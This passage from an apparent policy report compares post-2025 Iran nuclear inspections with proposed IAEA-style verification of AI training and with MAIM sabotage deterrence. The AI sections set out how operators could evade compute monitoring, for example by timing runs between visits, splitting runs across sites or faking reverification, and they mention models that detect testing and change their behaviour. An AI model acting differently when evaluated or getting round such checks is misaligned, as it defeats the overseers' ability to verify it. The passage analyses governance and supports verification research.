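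Asharq Al-Awsat (2026), an Arabic-language newspaper, reports that the IAEA also cannot locate 8,599.6 kg of low-enriched uranium. IAEA inspectors made two visits in the three months before the November report, both to Bushehr. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) notes that the agency cannot establish the condition of Iran's centrifuges either.

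The IAEA has never inspected the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant. Iran told the agency about the plant on 12 June 2025, the day of the Board's finding, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but the bombing started that day. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats think it is in the Isfahan tunnels, which the attackers bombed.

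Even a small plant could matter, because Iran has already done most of the work of enrichment. Engineers measure this work in separative work units. If *F* kilograms of feed yield *P* kilograms of product and *W* kilograms of waste, with uranium-235 shares of *f*, *p* and *w*, the work is

*P*·*V*(*p*) + *W*·*V*(*w*) − *F*·*V*(*f*), where *V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x*/(1 − *x*))

One significant quantity of uranium-235 amounts to 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, the usual level for weapons. Making that from natural uranium takes about 5,360 separative work units if the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235. Making it from 60% uranium takes about 62 units if the waste contains 20%. So roughly 99% of the enrichment work has already been done on the 60% stock. If a modern centrifuge does five units a year, 150 of them could do the remaining work in a month, though Iran would still have to turn the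 uranium into metal and build the rest of the bomb.

None of this is evidence that Iran has diverted anything. As Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) explains, an inability to verify is a weakness in international control, and it would look the same whether Iran had moved the uranium to a secret site or left it buried in a collapsed tunnel. Iran says its programme is peaceful. It enriched uranium to 60%, which no other country without a weapons programme has done. That was a good reason for suspicion before the strikes, but it doesn't show where the uranium is now.

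### The case that inspections had failed

Defenders of the strikes can point out that two decades of inspections had not stopped Iran from coming this close to a bomb. Iran had restricted inspectors' access for several years and left their questions unanswered. The Jewish Press editorial *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026) argues that the strikes happened because Iran had built up a stock far beyond any civilian need and refused to account for it. The claim about refusing to account for the stock gets the order of events wrong, because inspectors had verified the stock three days before the bombing and Iran stopped accounting for it afterwards.

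The plant at Isfahan is better evidence for this view. If it was ready for a visit the next day, Iran had probably worked on it for some time without declaring it at the planning stage, when states are supposed to do so. Inspectors may therefore have missed a third or fourth enrichment site while they were counting uranium at the others.

The inspectors had done most of what safeguards require. They had found the unexplained traces, measured the 60% stock and reported both to the Board. They had also reported "no credible indication of an ongoing, undeclared structured nuclear programme", in a passage RUSI quotes. But there was no effective response. The Board had not yet referred Iran to the Security Council, and American and Iranian negotiators were still talking when Israel attacked. The United States had abandoned the deal that had kept Iran's stock small.

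A defender of the strikes could reply, probably rightly, that the Russian and Chinese vetoes would have kept the Council from doing anything, as it has done nothing since September 2026. But that means governments could not agree on how to act on the inspectors' findings, a disagreement that better inspections would hardly have resolved.

Even a complete failure of inspections would not have made the strikes lawful. Masumy and Malakouti, in *The Erosion of Authority*, apply three conditions that the lawyer Michael Schmitt proposed for striking first: the enemy must intend to attack, must be capable of it, and must leave the defender no later opportunity to prevent it. Schmitt thinks that the strikes could meet this test. Masumy and Malakouti think they fail every part of it:

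- **Intent:** Iranian leaders had called for Israel's destruction, but they often made such speeches for an audience at home.
- **Capability:** Iran had no nuclear weapons, and what it might do with future ones was speculation.
- **Last opportunity:** negotiations were under way and might have gone on for months.

They add that only Australia, Britain, Israel and the United States accept the third condition as law. That condition has the same weakness as Israel's argument about timing in 1981, since the last chance to bomb a programme easily may come years before any attack. On the public evidence, Israel used preventive force in 2025 as it had in 1981, though against a programme much closer to a bomb.

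### The case that force ended the inspections

Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, says that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reverses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by the Iranian state outlet Press TV. In a September 2026 note to the agency, Iran called normal safeguards under continuous attack "materially impracticable" (Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026)).

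The dates largely support him. Inspectors were in the plants almost daily until the bombing began, and on the first day of the war they missed the visit from which they would have learned the most. They had regained access to nearly all the undamaged facilities when the second war interrupted their work again.

But the bombing did not make access impossible. In November 2026 the four Western powers told the Board, citing Grossi, that no technical reason now kept inspectors out of the damaged facilities (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Some tunnels may be unsafe, and some uranium may be under rubble. But Iran has also refused to give the IAEA a written account of its uranium, which it could do without letting anyone near it. It had begun cutting back access years before anyone bombed its enrichment plants.

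Iran also complains that the IAEA has taken sides. In 1981 the Board condemned Israel within five days of the raid on Osirak. In 2025 and 2026 most of its members voted for resolutions against Iran that the United States had helped to write. Grossi has been more even-handed, and told the Board in June 2026 that an attack on any nuclear facility was "unacceptable, a no-go, taboo". Iran has a fair point about the Board, but its safeguards agreement does not let it suspend inspections until the agency condemns the attacks.

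The inspections probably would not have stopped without both the strikes and Iran's decision to suspend cooperation. Iran would have had much less reason to do so if nobody had bombed it. If it had continued to cooperate after the strikes, the IAEA could by now have counted at least some of the uranium. After being bombed in 1981, Iraq admitted inspectors to its declared sites and hid its new work elsewhere. Iran closed its declared sites to inspectors, which alarmed other governments more but at least made them aware that they did not know what was there.

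### What the strikes delayed

The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that the June 2025 strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges and left "no identifiable route" to weapon-grade uranium at the plants they hit (reported in Iran International, *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says*, 2025). The think tank later assessed that the second war also wrecked essential facilities and killed people central to the weapons effort (summarized in Vilches Arguello, *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*, 2026). If so, the strikes set back Iran's ability to design a bomb as well as its ability to make the material, whereas the Osirak raid had affected only the material.

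In October 2026 Grossi said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the nuclear facilities damaged in either war, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. By June both the IAEA and Iran had said that Iran was no longer enriching uranium. Inspectors could not have ended enrichment by themselves, because they have no power to remove the centrifuges they report.

Negotiators had achieved part of it without a war, however. Under the 2015 deal Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, and inspectors could check that they stayed out of use. The deal's limits would have expired eventually, and Iran had kept the knowledge to rebuild. It also kept that knowledge after the strikes, except for what the dead scientists had not passed on.

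It is also unclear how long the delay will be. The Arms Control Association thinks the uranium enriched to 60% probably survived the first strikes. The tunnels under Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz, also survived. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* describes construction there as nearly finished. Iran said in 2020 that it would assemble several thousand advanced centrifuges a year at the site, and the halls may also be large enough for an enrichment plant. On 4 September 2026, President Trump told reporters that the United States might bomb Pickaxe "very soon", according to Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote*.

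Grossi's judgement about rebuilding concerns only the damaged sites, so it does not settle the matter. He has little evidence except satellite images, and in February the IAEA could not interpret the activity they showed at Natanz and Fordow. Such images reveal even less about a tunnel, and nothing about a workshop that nobody knows to photograph. After three months of the second war, the agency made no major changes to its assessment of the programme, according to The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran’s Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change* (2026). The new strikes may have achieved little, but it is more likely that the IAEA could not see their effects.

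The strikes have almost certainly lengthened the time Iran would need to build an arsenal. They may have delayed a first bomb much less, depending on whether Iran can reach its uranium enriched to 60% and still has a few hundred working centrifuges. The United States and Israel presumably have their own intelligence on both questions, but other governments would normally rely on the inspectors.

### Whether inspections help attackers

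Iran has accused Grossi of passing sensitive information about its facilities to Israel and the United States. *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*, published by Savage Minds, a newsletter sympathetic to Iran's complaints, repeats the accusation without citing evidence. American officials admitted in 1999 that intelligence officers had worked under cover among the UN inspectors in Iraq. That shows a government can misuse an inspection team, but nobody has shown that this happened in Iran.

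A second claim is that the IAEA gave the attackers an excuse, since each war began a day after a Board finding or an IAEA report on Iran. Preparations for wars like these take much longer than a day, and Israel cited its own intelligence as the reason for its decision in 2025. The reports may have helped the attackers choose when to attack and defend their decision in public, but they probably weren't the reason for it.

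The attackers also seem able to find targets without inspectors. They struck sites that the IAEA's June 2026 reports do not discuss but that the Institute for Science and International Security links to weapons work. Iran has not opened Pickaxe to inspectors, but Trump said of the site, "We know everybody that's moving." Natanz and Fordow had been public knowledge for well over a decade.

Even so, inspectors learn things that are hard to see from above, including each plant's layout, which rooms hold the material and how much is there. A floor plan would help an attacker decide how many bombs to use on an underground hall. The IAEA is supposed to keep such details secret, but journalists regularly see its confidential reports to member states.

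In November 2026 Iran's mission in Vienna said that an enemy could use inspectors' information to target Iranian facilities. That fear makes most sense now that the bombing has happened. If inspectors found 200 kg of intact uranium in a tunnel at Isfahan, they would have to report it to a Board that includes the United States, whose president was openly considering more strikes. The inspection that reassured Germany would also give the American air force a damage assessment. But secrecy is also dangerous, because an attacker who doesn't know where the uranium is may bomb every place it could be.

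The Jewish Press editorial calls transparency "the surest protection against attack". The events of June 2025 are poor evidence for this, because Israel attacked plants that inspectors were visiting almost daily. They don't refute it either, since Iran had never been fully transparent. Dolzikova thinks it is far from clear that complete openness would have prevented the attack. She thinks it was reasonable for Pezeshkian to ask President Macron of France what guarantee Iran would have if it cooperated again.

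Dolzikova warns that the strikes could convince other governments that openness does not prevent an attack and may even help the attacker. A nuclear-weapon state under the NPT and a nuclear-armed state outside it attacked a member without nuclear weapons whose plants were under safeguards. That concern matters little to New Zealand, which has no enrichment plant and no likely attacker, but much more to governments with advanced nuclear technology and a powerful rival. Those are also the governments that other states most want to inspect.

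So far no wave of departures from the NPT has followed. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2025, the same number as in 2024. But a worried government could stay in the treaty and still decline the Additional Protocol, tell the IAEA about new plants as late as possible, or build them underground. Eslami says Iran built its underground sites because of American and Israeli threats. Such changes would take years to show up in the agency's statistics.

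Dolzikova suggests giving facilities under safeguards special protection in international law, so that a state would gain some security by admitting inspectors. She acknowledges that nobody could then lawfully bomb such a facility, even if its owner were about to build a weapon. Israel and the United States would be reluctant to accept that, and a promise of protection would mean little to Iran unless they did.

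## Proposals for AI agreements with inspection

In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, each proposed an international agency for AI modelled on the IAEA. Arms control specialists soon objected. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, argued that the two technologies are too different, and Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, thought the IAEA model seemed reasonable only at first. Researchers have since worked out in some detail what such an agency could inspect and how a government might deceive it.

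### Chips in place of uranium

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months. Only a few companies can make these chips, and an inspector can count them, so most proposals treat them as the counterpart of nuclear material. The other parts of safeguards have rough counterparts too:

| Nuclear safeguards | AI agreement |
|---|---|
| Nuclear material | Advanced AI chips |
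| Declared facilities | Declared data centres |
| Significant quantity | A limit on the arithmetic operations used to train one model, such as 10^26 |
| Material accounting | Checks that declared work explains how the chips spent their time |
| Exports only under safeguards | Chip sales only to states that accept inspection |

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes starting with national law. Each government would require its companies to give notice of their largest training runs and report how they use large data centres. An International AI Agency would then check that governments were applying these rules. Like the IAEA, it would also promote research and share the benefits.

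A second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would give states a reason to take part, because no state could import advanced chips unless the agency had certified its rules. The NPT similarly uses access to reactor fuel as an incentive. Under the agreement, every advanced chip would have a unique number in a registry, and auditors would check a random sample.

A stricter design comes from Ian Hogarth, who chaired Britain's AI Safety Institute when Wasil described it. One international laboratory would do all research on superintelligence. As under the Baruch Plan, such work anywhere else would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

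The training limit, like the significant quantity, is a rough proxy for danger. Regulators can estimate a training run's computation in advance, but they often learn what the model can do only after it exists. In 2024, Belfield described 10^26 operations as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny and said no run had yet been that large. Developers have probably passed it since, so an agreement signed now would have to set a higher limit or accept that some models above it already exist.

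### How often inspectors would have to look

Suppose that an agreement forbids training runs of 10^26 operations or more. If *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of chips, and *r* the rate that each chip sustains, the run takes

*t* = *C* / (*N* × *r*)

If each chip ran at 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40% of the peak rate of Nvidia's H100, 10,000 chips would take about 290 days, 100,000 would take about 29 days, and a million would take three days.

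Inspectors would have to find the run early enough for governments to respond. If the run takes *t* days, governments need *R* days to stop it, and any visit would reveal a run in progress, visits can be no more than *t* − *R* days apart. With two weeks to respond, inspectors could visit the site with 10,000 chips every nine months but would have to visit the one with 100,000 every 15 days. With a million chips, the run would end before governments could respond, however often inspectors visited. Two weeks is also optimistic, since the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 but did not report this to the Security Council until September 2026.

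Inspectors who came only every 91 days would still have about a 32% chance of arriving during a 29-day run that began at a random time. An operator who knew the dates could fit the run between visits, so surprise visits would help. The chemical weapons treaty offers a precedent. Wasil notes that it allows inspectors to begin a "challenge inspection" within 12 hours of giving notice.

If the chips kept records that nobody could alter, inspectors could also discover a run after it ended. That might deter a cautious government, but the forbidden model would already exist. A state that has diverted used reactor fuel still needs one to three months to turn it into bomb parts. A developer would also need time to refine and test a new model, but there is no agreed estimate of how long.

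The problem grows with the size of lawful data centres. Belfield cites a projection that the largest run in 2030 could use 2 × 10^29 operations and tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips. Ten million such chips could do 10^26 operations in about seven hours. A state with a data centre that large would have a very short breakout time for any limit near today's level, even if it had never broken a rule. An agreement would have to cap the size of data centres, much as the 2015 deal capped Iran's centrifuges, or require continuous monitoring of what the chips were doing.

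### Checking what the chips did

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), gives inspectors two tasks. They must confirm that declared work follows the rules, and that nobody is doing undeclared work in a known or hidden data centre.

An operator would first declare its chips and the work they had done. Any running time not explained by this work would correspond to material unaccounted for (MUF). At the rate used above, 100,000 chips can do about 1.26 × 10^27 operations in a year, so a forbidden run would take up about 8% of that year's running time. Inspectors could detect this with accounts accurate to 1%. But if ten such data centres could train one model together, each could hide a tenth of the run within the 1% margin of error.

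Splitting a training run across separate data centres is becoming easier, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect advances in this kind of distributed training. They warn that inspectors may have to watch even fairly small sites, with perhaps 5,000 chips each. Twenty such sites could complete the run in 29 days if they worked together without losing speed.

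Inspectors could test a declaration by repeating part of it. They would pick random stretches of the declared work, run them again in a data centre that both sides trusted, and compare the results. If a fraction *f* of the stretches is false, the chance that *n* checks include at least one false stretch is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

When *f* is 8%, 36 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one false stretch. That compares well with a reprocessing plant, where measurement error can hide many bombs' worth of plutonium. But the calculation assumes that a false stretch will fail when somebody repeats it. A cheat might design code or data to pass the check, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such tricks as an unsolved problem. An operator could also exaggerate how long honest work took and use the spare time for something else. To catch this, inspectors would need to know how fast the work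 should have run, and might compare that speed with power meter readings. The trusted data centre does not exist yet, and Scher and Thiergart call it "a tall order".

The methods differ greatly in what they could find and how soon anyone could use them. Baker and colleagues and Scher and Thiergart assess most of those below:

| Method | What it could reveal | What could defeat it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
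| Declarations and inventories | Gaps between an operator's list and what inspectors find | Leaving out a whole site | Simple, but no agency can require them |
| Site visits and cameras | Missing or extra chips | Refused access; smuggled chips | Could begin at once, with access |
| Remote chip tracking | Chips that have moved | Stealing a chip's secret key | Needs more secure chips |
| Records kept by the chips | What each chip ran | Tampering; a dishonest supplier | Some features exist, but not secure enough |
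| Taps on links between chips | Work that does not match the declaration | Disguised work; tampering | Needs new devices and analysis |
| Power meters and other sensors | Unexplained use of chips | Disguised or wasteful work | Needs research and a trusted data centre |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any breach, including a hidden site | A few loyal accomplices | Nearly ready |
| National intelligence | Any breach, including a hidden site | Good concealment | Already in use, but hard for others to check |

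Remote tracking would rely on the speed of light. If a server receives a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds of contacting it, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 km away. Several servers in different places could narrow down its position without revealing the exact address. But each chip proves its identity with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could use another machine to impersonate the chip at the declared location.

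Limiting the connections between chips looks more practical. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry the text of a chatbot's answers but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange during training. At the rate used above, one such group would need about 62 years to perform 10^26 operations. Inspectors would have to visit and monitor the site but would not need to see any code. Scher and Thiergart also think that a secure processor beside each chip, in a case that destroys the chip if anyone interferes with it, could be ready for testing and fitting to existing chips in under two years. Most of the other methods they review would need years of research.

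Hidden data centres are a separate problem, as hidden workshops were in Iraq. Scher and Thiergart propose focusing on tracking chips from the factory, because they think a secret data centre may be hard to find. Tracking works best for chips not yet made. For those already sold, inspectors would need an accurate starting inventory, but some chips have already been smuggled and could be missing from it.

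Whistleblowers may reveal violations that instruments miss. According to Wasil, Iranian whistleblowers exposed their country's secret nuclear work in the early 2000s. A large AI training project also needs many staff, who might report it. But a state could choose loyal staff and threaten their families to keep them quiet.

Outsiders could help without any access by compiling a public database of news, research papers, company announcements and chip shipments. Krawec compared 24 IAEA tools with possible AI versions and judged this database to be among the easiest to build. The IAEA's nuclear version updates twice a day, and its analysts check it by hand. Krawec rated voluntary reporting by AI companies as moderately feasible and compulsory hardware inventories as much less feasible, because the inventories would need an agency that does not yet exist.

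An agreement signed soon would therefore depend mainly on visits, people and spies. Scher and Thiergart are fairly optimistic about this, because inspectors with enough access can often do without the missing technology. But the agreement would be vulnerable if a government shut inspectors out, as Iran did in 2025. Inspections would also be riskier for the host than they are at a nuclear plant, because a spy on the inspection team could steal the AI model.

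Scher and Thiergart suggest that a mutually trusted AI system might eventually examine a rival's model and report only whether it complied. Verified AI could suit that role if both governments had a proof that it would disclose nothing else. Each side would still have to trust the computer running the system, and the proof would not cover leaks omitted from the proof's model of the world.

### Where the comparison breaks down

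Material accounting works because removing uranium from a building leaves a shortfall that inspectors can measure. A trained model consists of weights, the numbers that training has adjusted, and anyone with access can copy them without removing the original, so an inspector could find every chip in place while a forbidden model was running in another country. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it.

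Strong security could keep a model's weights inside a monitored data centre. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Stopping a government would require stronger security. Some developers also publish their weights, and inspectors cannot recall them afterwards.

The training limit would also become less effective over time. A bomb still takes kilograms of plutonium, but better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that once took 10^26 operations would take about 3 × 10^24 after five years, and 10,000 chips could train it in nine days instead of 290. The limit would have to fall to keep the same models out of reach. Belfield expects the threshold for scrutiny to rise, so that it continues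 to affect only a few companies. A regulator can justify raising a threshold for paperwork, but raising the limit would defeat a ban on a particular dangerous capability. A limit on the main training run alone would also miss improvements that developers make to a model afterward.

AI has many more civilian uses than nuclear technology. Inspectors could ignore most of them by looking only at the largest data centres, but the same chips that train a forbidden model can also run a bank's customer service chatbot. A ban on larger models would deprive everyone of whatever good those models might have done, whereas a state that gives up enrichment can still buy reactor fuel.

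Rules about a model's behaviour would be harder to check than rules about its size because a model, unlike plutonium, can act differently when it is inspected. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that recent models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour, and that full access to the weights does not solve this problem.

### Objections to an IAEA for AI

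Horowitz and Kahn (2025) think these differences make the whole approach a mistake, as they explain in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. They describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get. They argue that plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition but chips do not. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China despite American export controls, and the controls give Chinese companies a strong reason to make their own. Models a little behind the best may also be good enough for most military and criminal purposes.

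Horowitz and Kahn's other main argument is that even a crude nuclear bomb changes a country's position at once, while AI becomes more useful gradually, so inspectors would have no obvious threshold to enforce. They would rather improve existing regulators and standards bodies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

Belfield replies that the chip supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. The Nuclear Suppliers Group controls items with both civilian and weapons uses, each of which has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Many steps in making AI chips are done by only one to three companies. Nearly all the most advanced chips come from TSMC in Taiwan, which depends on machines from ASML in the Netherlands.

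Horowitz and Kahn know this and think it is temporary. They are probably right, but they make the nuclear case look easier than it was. Natural uranium is not especially scarce, and the difficulty of enriching it held Iraq back. Nuclear limits therefore also relied on a manufacturing problem that determined states could eventually solve. That problem lasted long enough for most governments to join a treaty. Chips may not stay hard to make for as long, because their market is far larger, so an agreement would need to include China before Chinese factories caught up.

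Their argument about gradual value matters less for the acute risk period. They accept that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, though they call the idea unproven. An agreement to prevent that single breakthrough would have something like a threshold to enforce, even if nobody knows exactly where it is. Their case is much stronger for the misuse of ordinary models. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, recommends using "adaptation buffers", the time before a dangerous ability spreads widely, to build defences. She considers this more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop the spread.

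Wasil is more sympathetic to the IAEA model but doubts that it can withstand powerful governments. An AI agency's findings would probably go to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China have vetoes. He also notes that the United States concluded in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, yet the organization that polices those weapons opened no official investigation. Governments created the IAEA after atomic bombs had destroyed two cities, whereas experts still disagree about whether AI could cause a comparable disaster.

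His own reply is that an AI agreement would only have to last until researchers learned how to build advanced systems safely, which might take 10, 30 or 50 years. That makes a weaker agreement worth having, because the research would survive the agreement's collapse. But the United States left the Iran deal after three years, which is much shorter than any of those periods. If states kept buying chips during an AI agreement, its collapse could also start a faster race than the one the agreement had interrupted.

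Brundage wrote *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* during the bombing of Iran. He observed that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings, yet they had not prevented the war. Inspectors can establish facts, but they cannot tell governments how to respond to a state that no longer wants to follow the rules.

Brundage adds that inspections leave a "last mile" of uncertainty. The IAEA could measure Iran's enrichment but could not determine whether its leaders had decided to build a bomb. An AI agency could probably track the ten largest data centres, but not the top thousand. It might also struggle to tell whether a company had switched off a safety feature that was slowing its automated research. That change could take minutes, and he thinks it at least plausible that breakout times in AI will be that short.

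Brundage still supports an IAEA for AI. Almost nobody wants an AI system to escape control or help terrorists make biological weapons, so he thinks governments could agree on minimum standards and let auditors check compliance. Each government would then know that its rivals were taking basic precautions. He also thinks the war might not have happened if the 2015 deal had survived.

That last point is a better answer to his own objection than the appeal to shared interests. Israel feared what Iran could do with its plants, even if Iran obeyed the rules. The deal addressed that fear by keeping Iran about a year from a bomb, which the NPT alone did not require. Similarly, if inspectors certified that a huge data centre complied with a weak rule, that would do little to calm a rival who feared what its operator could do with it next month.

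### International talks since September 2026

On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal in New York for companies to accept mandatory pre-release tests of their models and independent audits. They also want UN members to work towards an institution that would set standards and help with verification, and Støre compared it to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

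Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries and the European Commission behind the appeal. The appeal does not ask anyone to slow down. The United States, China, France, Italy and Britain were not among the first signatories, according to DCNews' Romanian report *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. Stubb would like the new body to be part of the UN, but said he would keep other options open so that nobody rejected it for that reason alone.

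Two days later Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, addressed the Security Council. Amodei called for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, stronger verification, and international reporting of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). These measures would need some inspection, but none would cap the size of a training run.

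The American government rejected a global regulator at the same meeting. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wanted each country to develop its own expertise and share good practice. The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, as quoted in Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation and cooperation across borders.

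After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington that week, the United States and China announced a more limited agreement to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would also cover ways to test advanced models and keep human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

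Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Neither government included this in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported only that Xi had urged both countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The two governments were still arguing about American limits on chip sales. The leaders were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

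Washington and Beijing have announced nothing that would let a foreign inspector into a data centre. The incident channel resembles a Cold War hotline more than safeguards, because each government decides what to tell the other. It could still be a first step, since the IAEA began work in 1957 and its Board approved the model for comprehensive safeguards agreements only in 1971. The signatories of the Norwegian and Finnish appeal could set up an agency sooner by going ahead without the two largest AI powers, but its inspectors would have no right to enter the data centres that worry people most.

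## Proposals to enforce AI limits by threat or sabotage

A government can still threaten to disable the data centres it fears most, even if inspectors cannot enter them. Some researchers think such threats could deter the great powers from the most dangerous AI projects. This would be a form of unilateral counterproliferation, but the most likely targets would be the United States and China, which can retaliate much more forcefully than Iraq or Syria could.

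### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) name and describe in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI.

They argue that a state that builds superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would endanger its rivals, because it could either use the AI to dominate them or lose control of it and put everyone at risk. Great powers would therefore try to stop a rival's project. They could do so because a project of this size is hard to hide and fairly easy to disrupt, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, while protecting it would be slow and expensive. Each government holds back because it expects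 its rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance.

MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still retaliate, but the two are only loosely comparable. A government retaliates after a nuclear attack that everyone can see, whereas under MAIM it has to act before the AI it fears exists, relying on its spies' judgement of what a project is for. That makes MAIM closer to Israel's strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor, except that each side is both a potential attacker and a potential target.

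Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that governments could make this less dangerous by agreeing on an escalation ladder (a shared understanding of which responses are limited and which mean war) and by building large data centres far from cities. A state could also demand inspections and threaten sabotage if its rival refused, and the two might eventually share an off-switch. Inspections that began under such a threat would resemble Taiwan's in the 1970s more than those of an ordinary NPT member.

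### When the threat would work

Suppose that a state gains *V* if its project succeeds and loses *C* if a rival sabotages it, both compared with holding back. Let *p* be the chance that the rival notices in time and stops the project. Holding back is the better choice when

*p* > *V* / (*V* + *C*)

If the value of success (*V*) is nine times the loss from sabotage (*C*), the threat deters a state only if the chance of stopping its project (*p*) exceeds 90%. A rival with a 90% chance of noticing the project in time and a 90% chance of then stopping it has only an 81% chance overall. MAIM assumes that success would bring dominance over every other state, so *V* is enormous. Limited sabotage keeps *C* small, which makes war less likely but also weakens the threat.

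The rival must also be willing to carry out its threat. Let *q* be the chance that the project would bring dominance if left alone, *L* the loss to the rival in that case, *s* the chance that sabotage works, *w* the chance that sabotage starts a war, and *D* the cost of the war. Sabotage is worthwhile when

*q* × *s* × *L* > *w* × *D*

If war and domination are equally bad, *q* is 10% and *s* is 90%, sabotage is justified only if the risk of war is below 9%. Sabotage would be easier to justify late in a project, when *q* is higher, but the government would then have less time to succeed.

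*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that MAIM does not settle into a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only its own choice. This claim is too strong in general, because mutual restraint is an equilibrium whenever both conditions hold for both sides. The post's other objection, that MAIM raises the risk of miscalculation, is much more convincing, because nobody can measure *p*, *q* or *w*, and two governments could estimate them very differently.

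Governments may not agree that there is anything to deter. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that MAIM works only if the key decision-makers already believe in it. Governments will not make threats over superintelligence if they doubt it is coming, or hold back because of threats they have never heard. In public, at least, the United States and China spent the autumn of 2026 arranging talks on AI rather than threatening each other's data centres.

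Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that rivals would find it harder to reliably observe each other's AI projects than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, had earlier judged that a superintelligence project would probably be too large to keep secret. Both could be right, because satellites can find an enormous data centre, but it looks much the same from above whether it is answering customers' questions or training a dangerous model. An attacker therefore risks missing the dangerous project or bombing a data centre that is only serving customers.

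In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025), Hendrycks and Khoja replied to the debate over the original paper. They argue that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway once they saw a rival's project as a danger to their survival, and that the right measures could turn this impulse into stable deterrence. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks governments could simply decline MAIM. But a government with a strong urge to sabotage a rival still needs intelligence to pick the right target and moment. If it cannot observe the rival well, that urge makes a mistaken attack more likely.

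Katzke and Futerman start from much the same view of states but recommend a different policy. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, above all by undermining other countries' nuclear deterrents, racing to build it invites an attack. They conclude that states would prefer mutual restraint to a race if each could verify that the others were holding back. On this view, the fear of sabotage is a reason to negotiate inspections, and relying on that fear alone would be risky.

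### The Threat of Sabotage scenario

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) examines a similar future, Threat of Sabotage, in which AI progress stalls without formal cooperation because each country expects others to interfere if it goes too far. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development.

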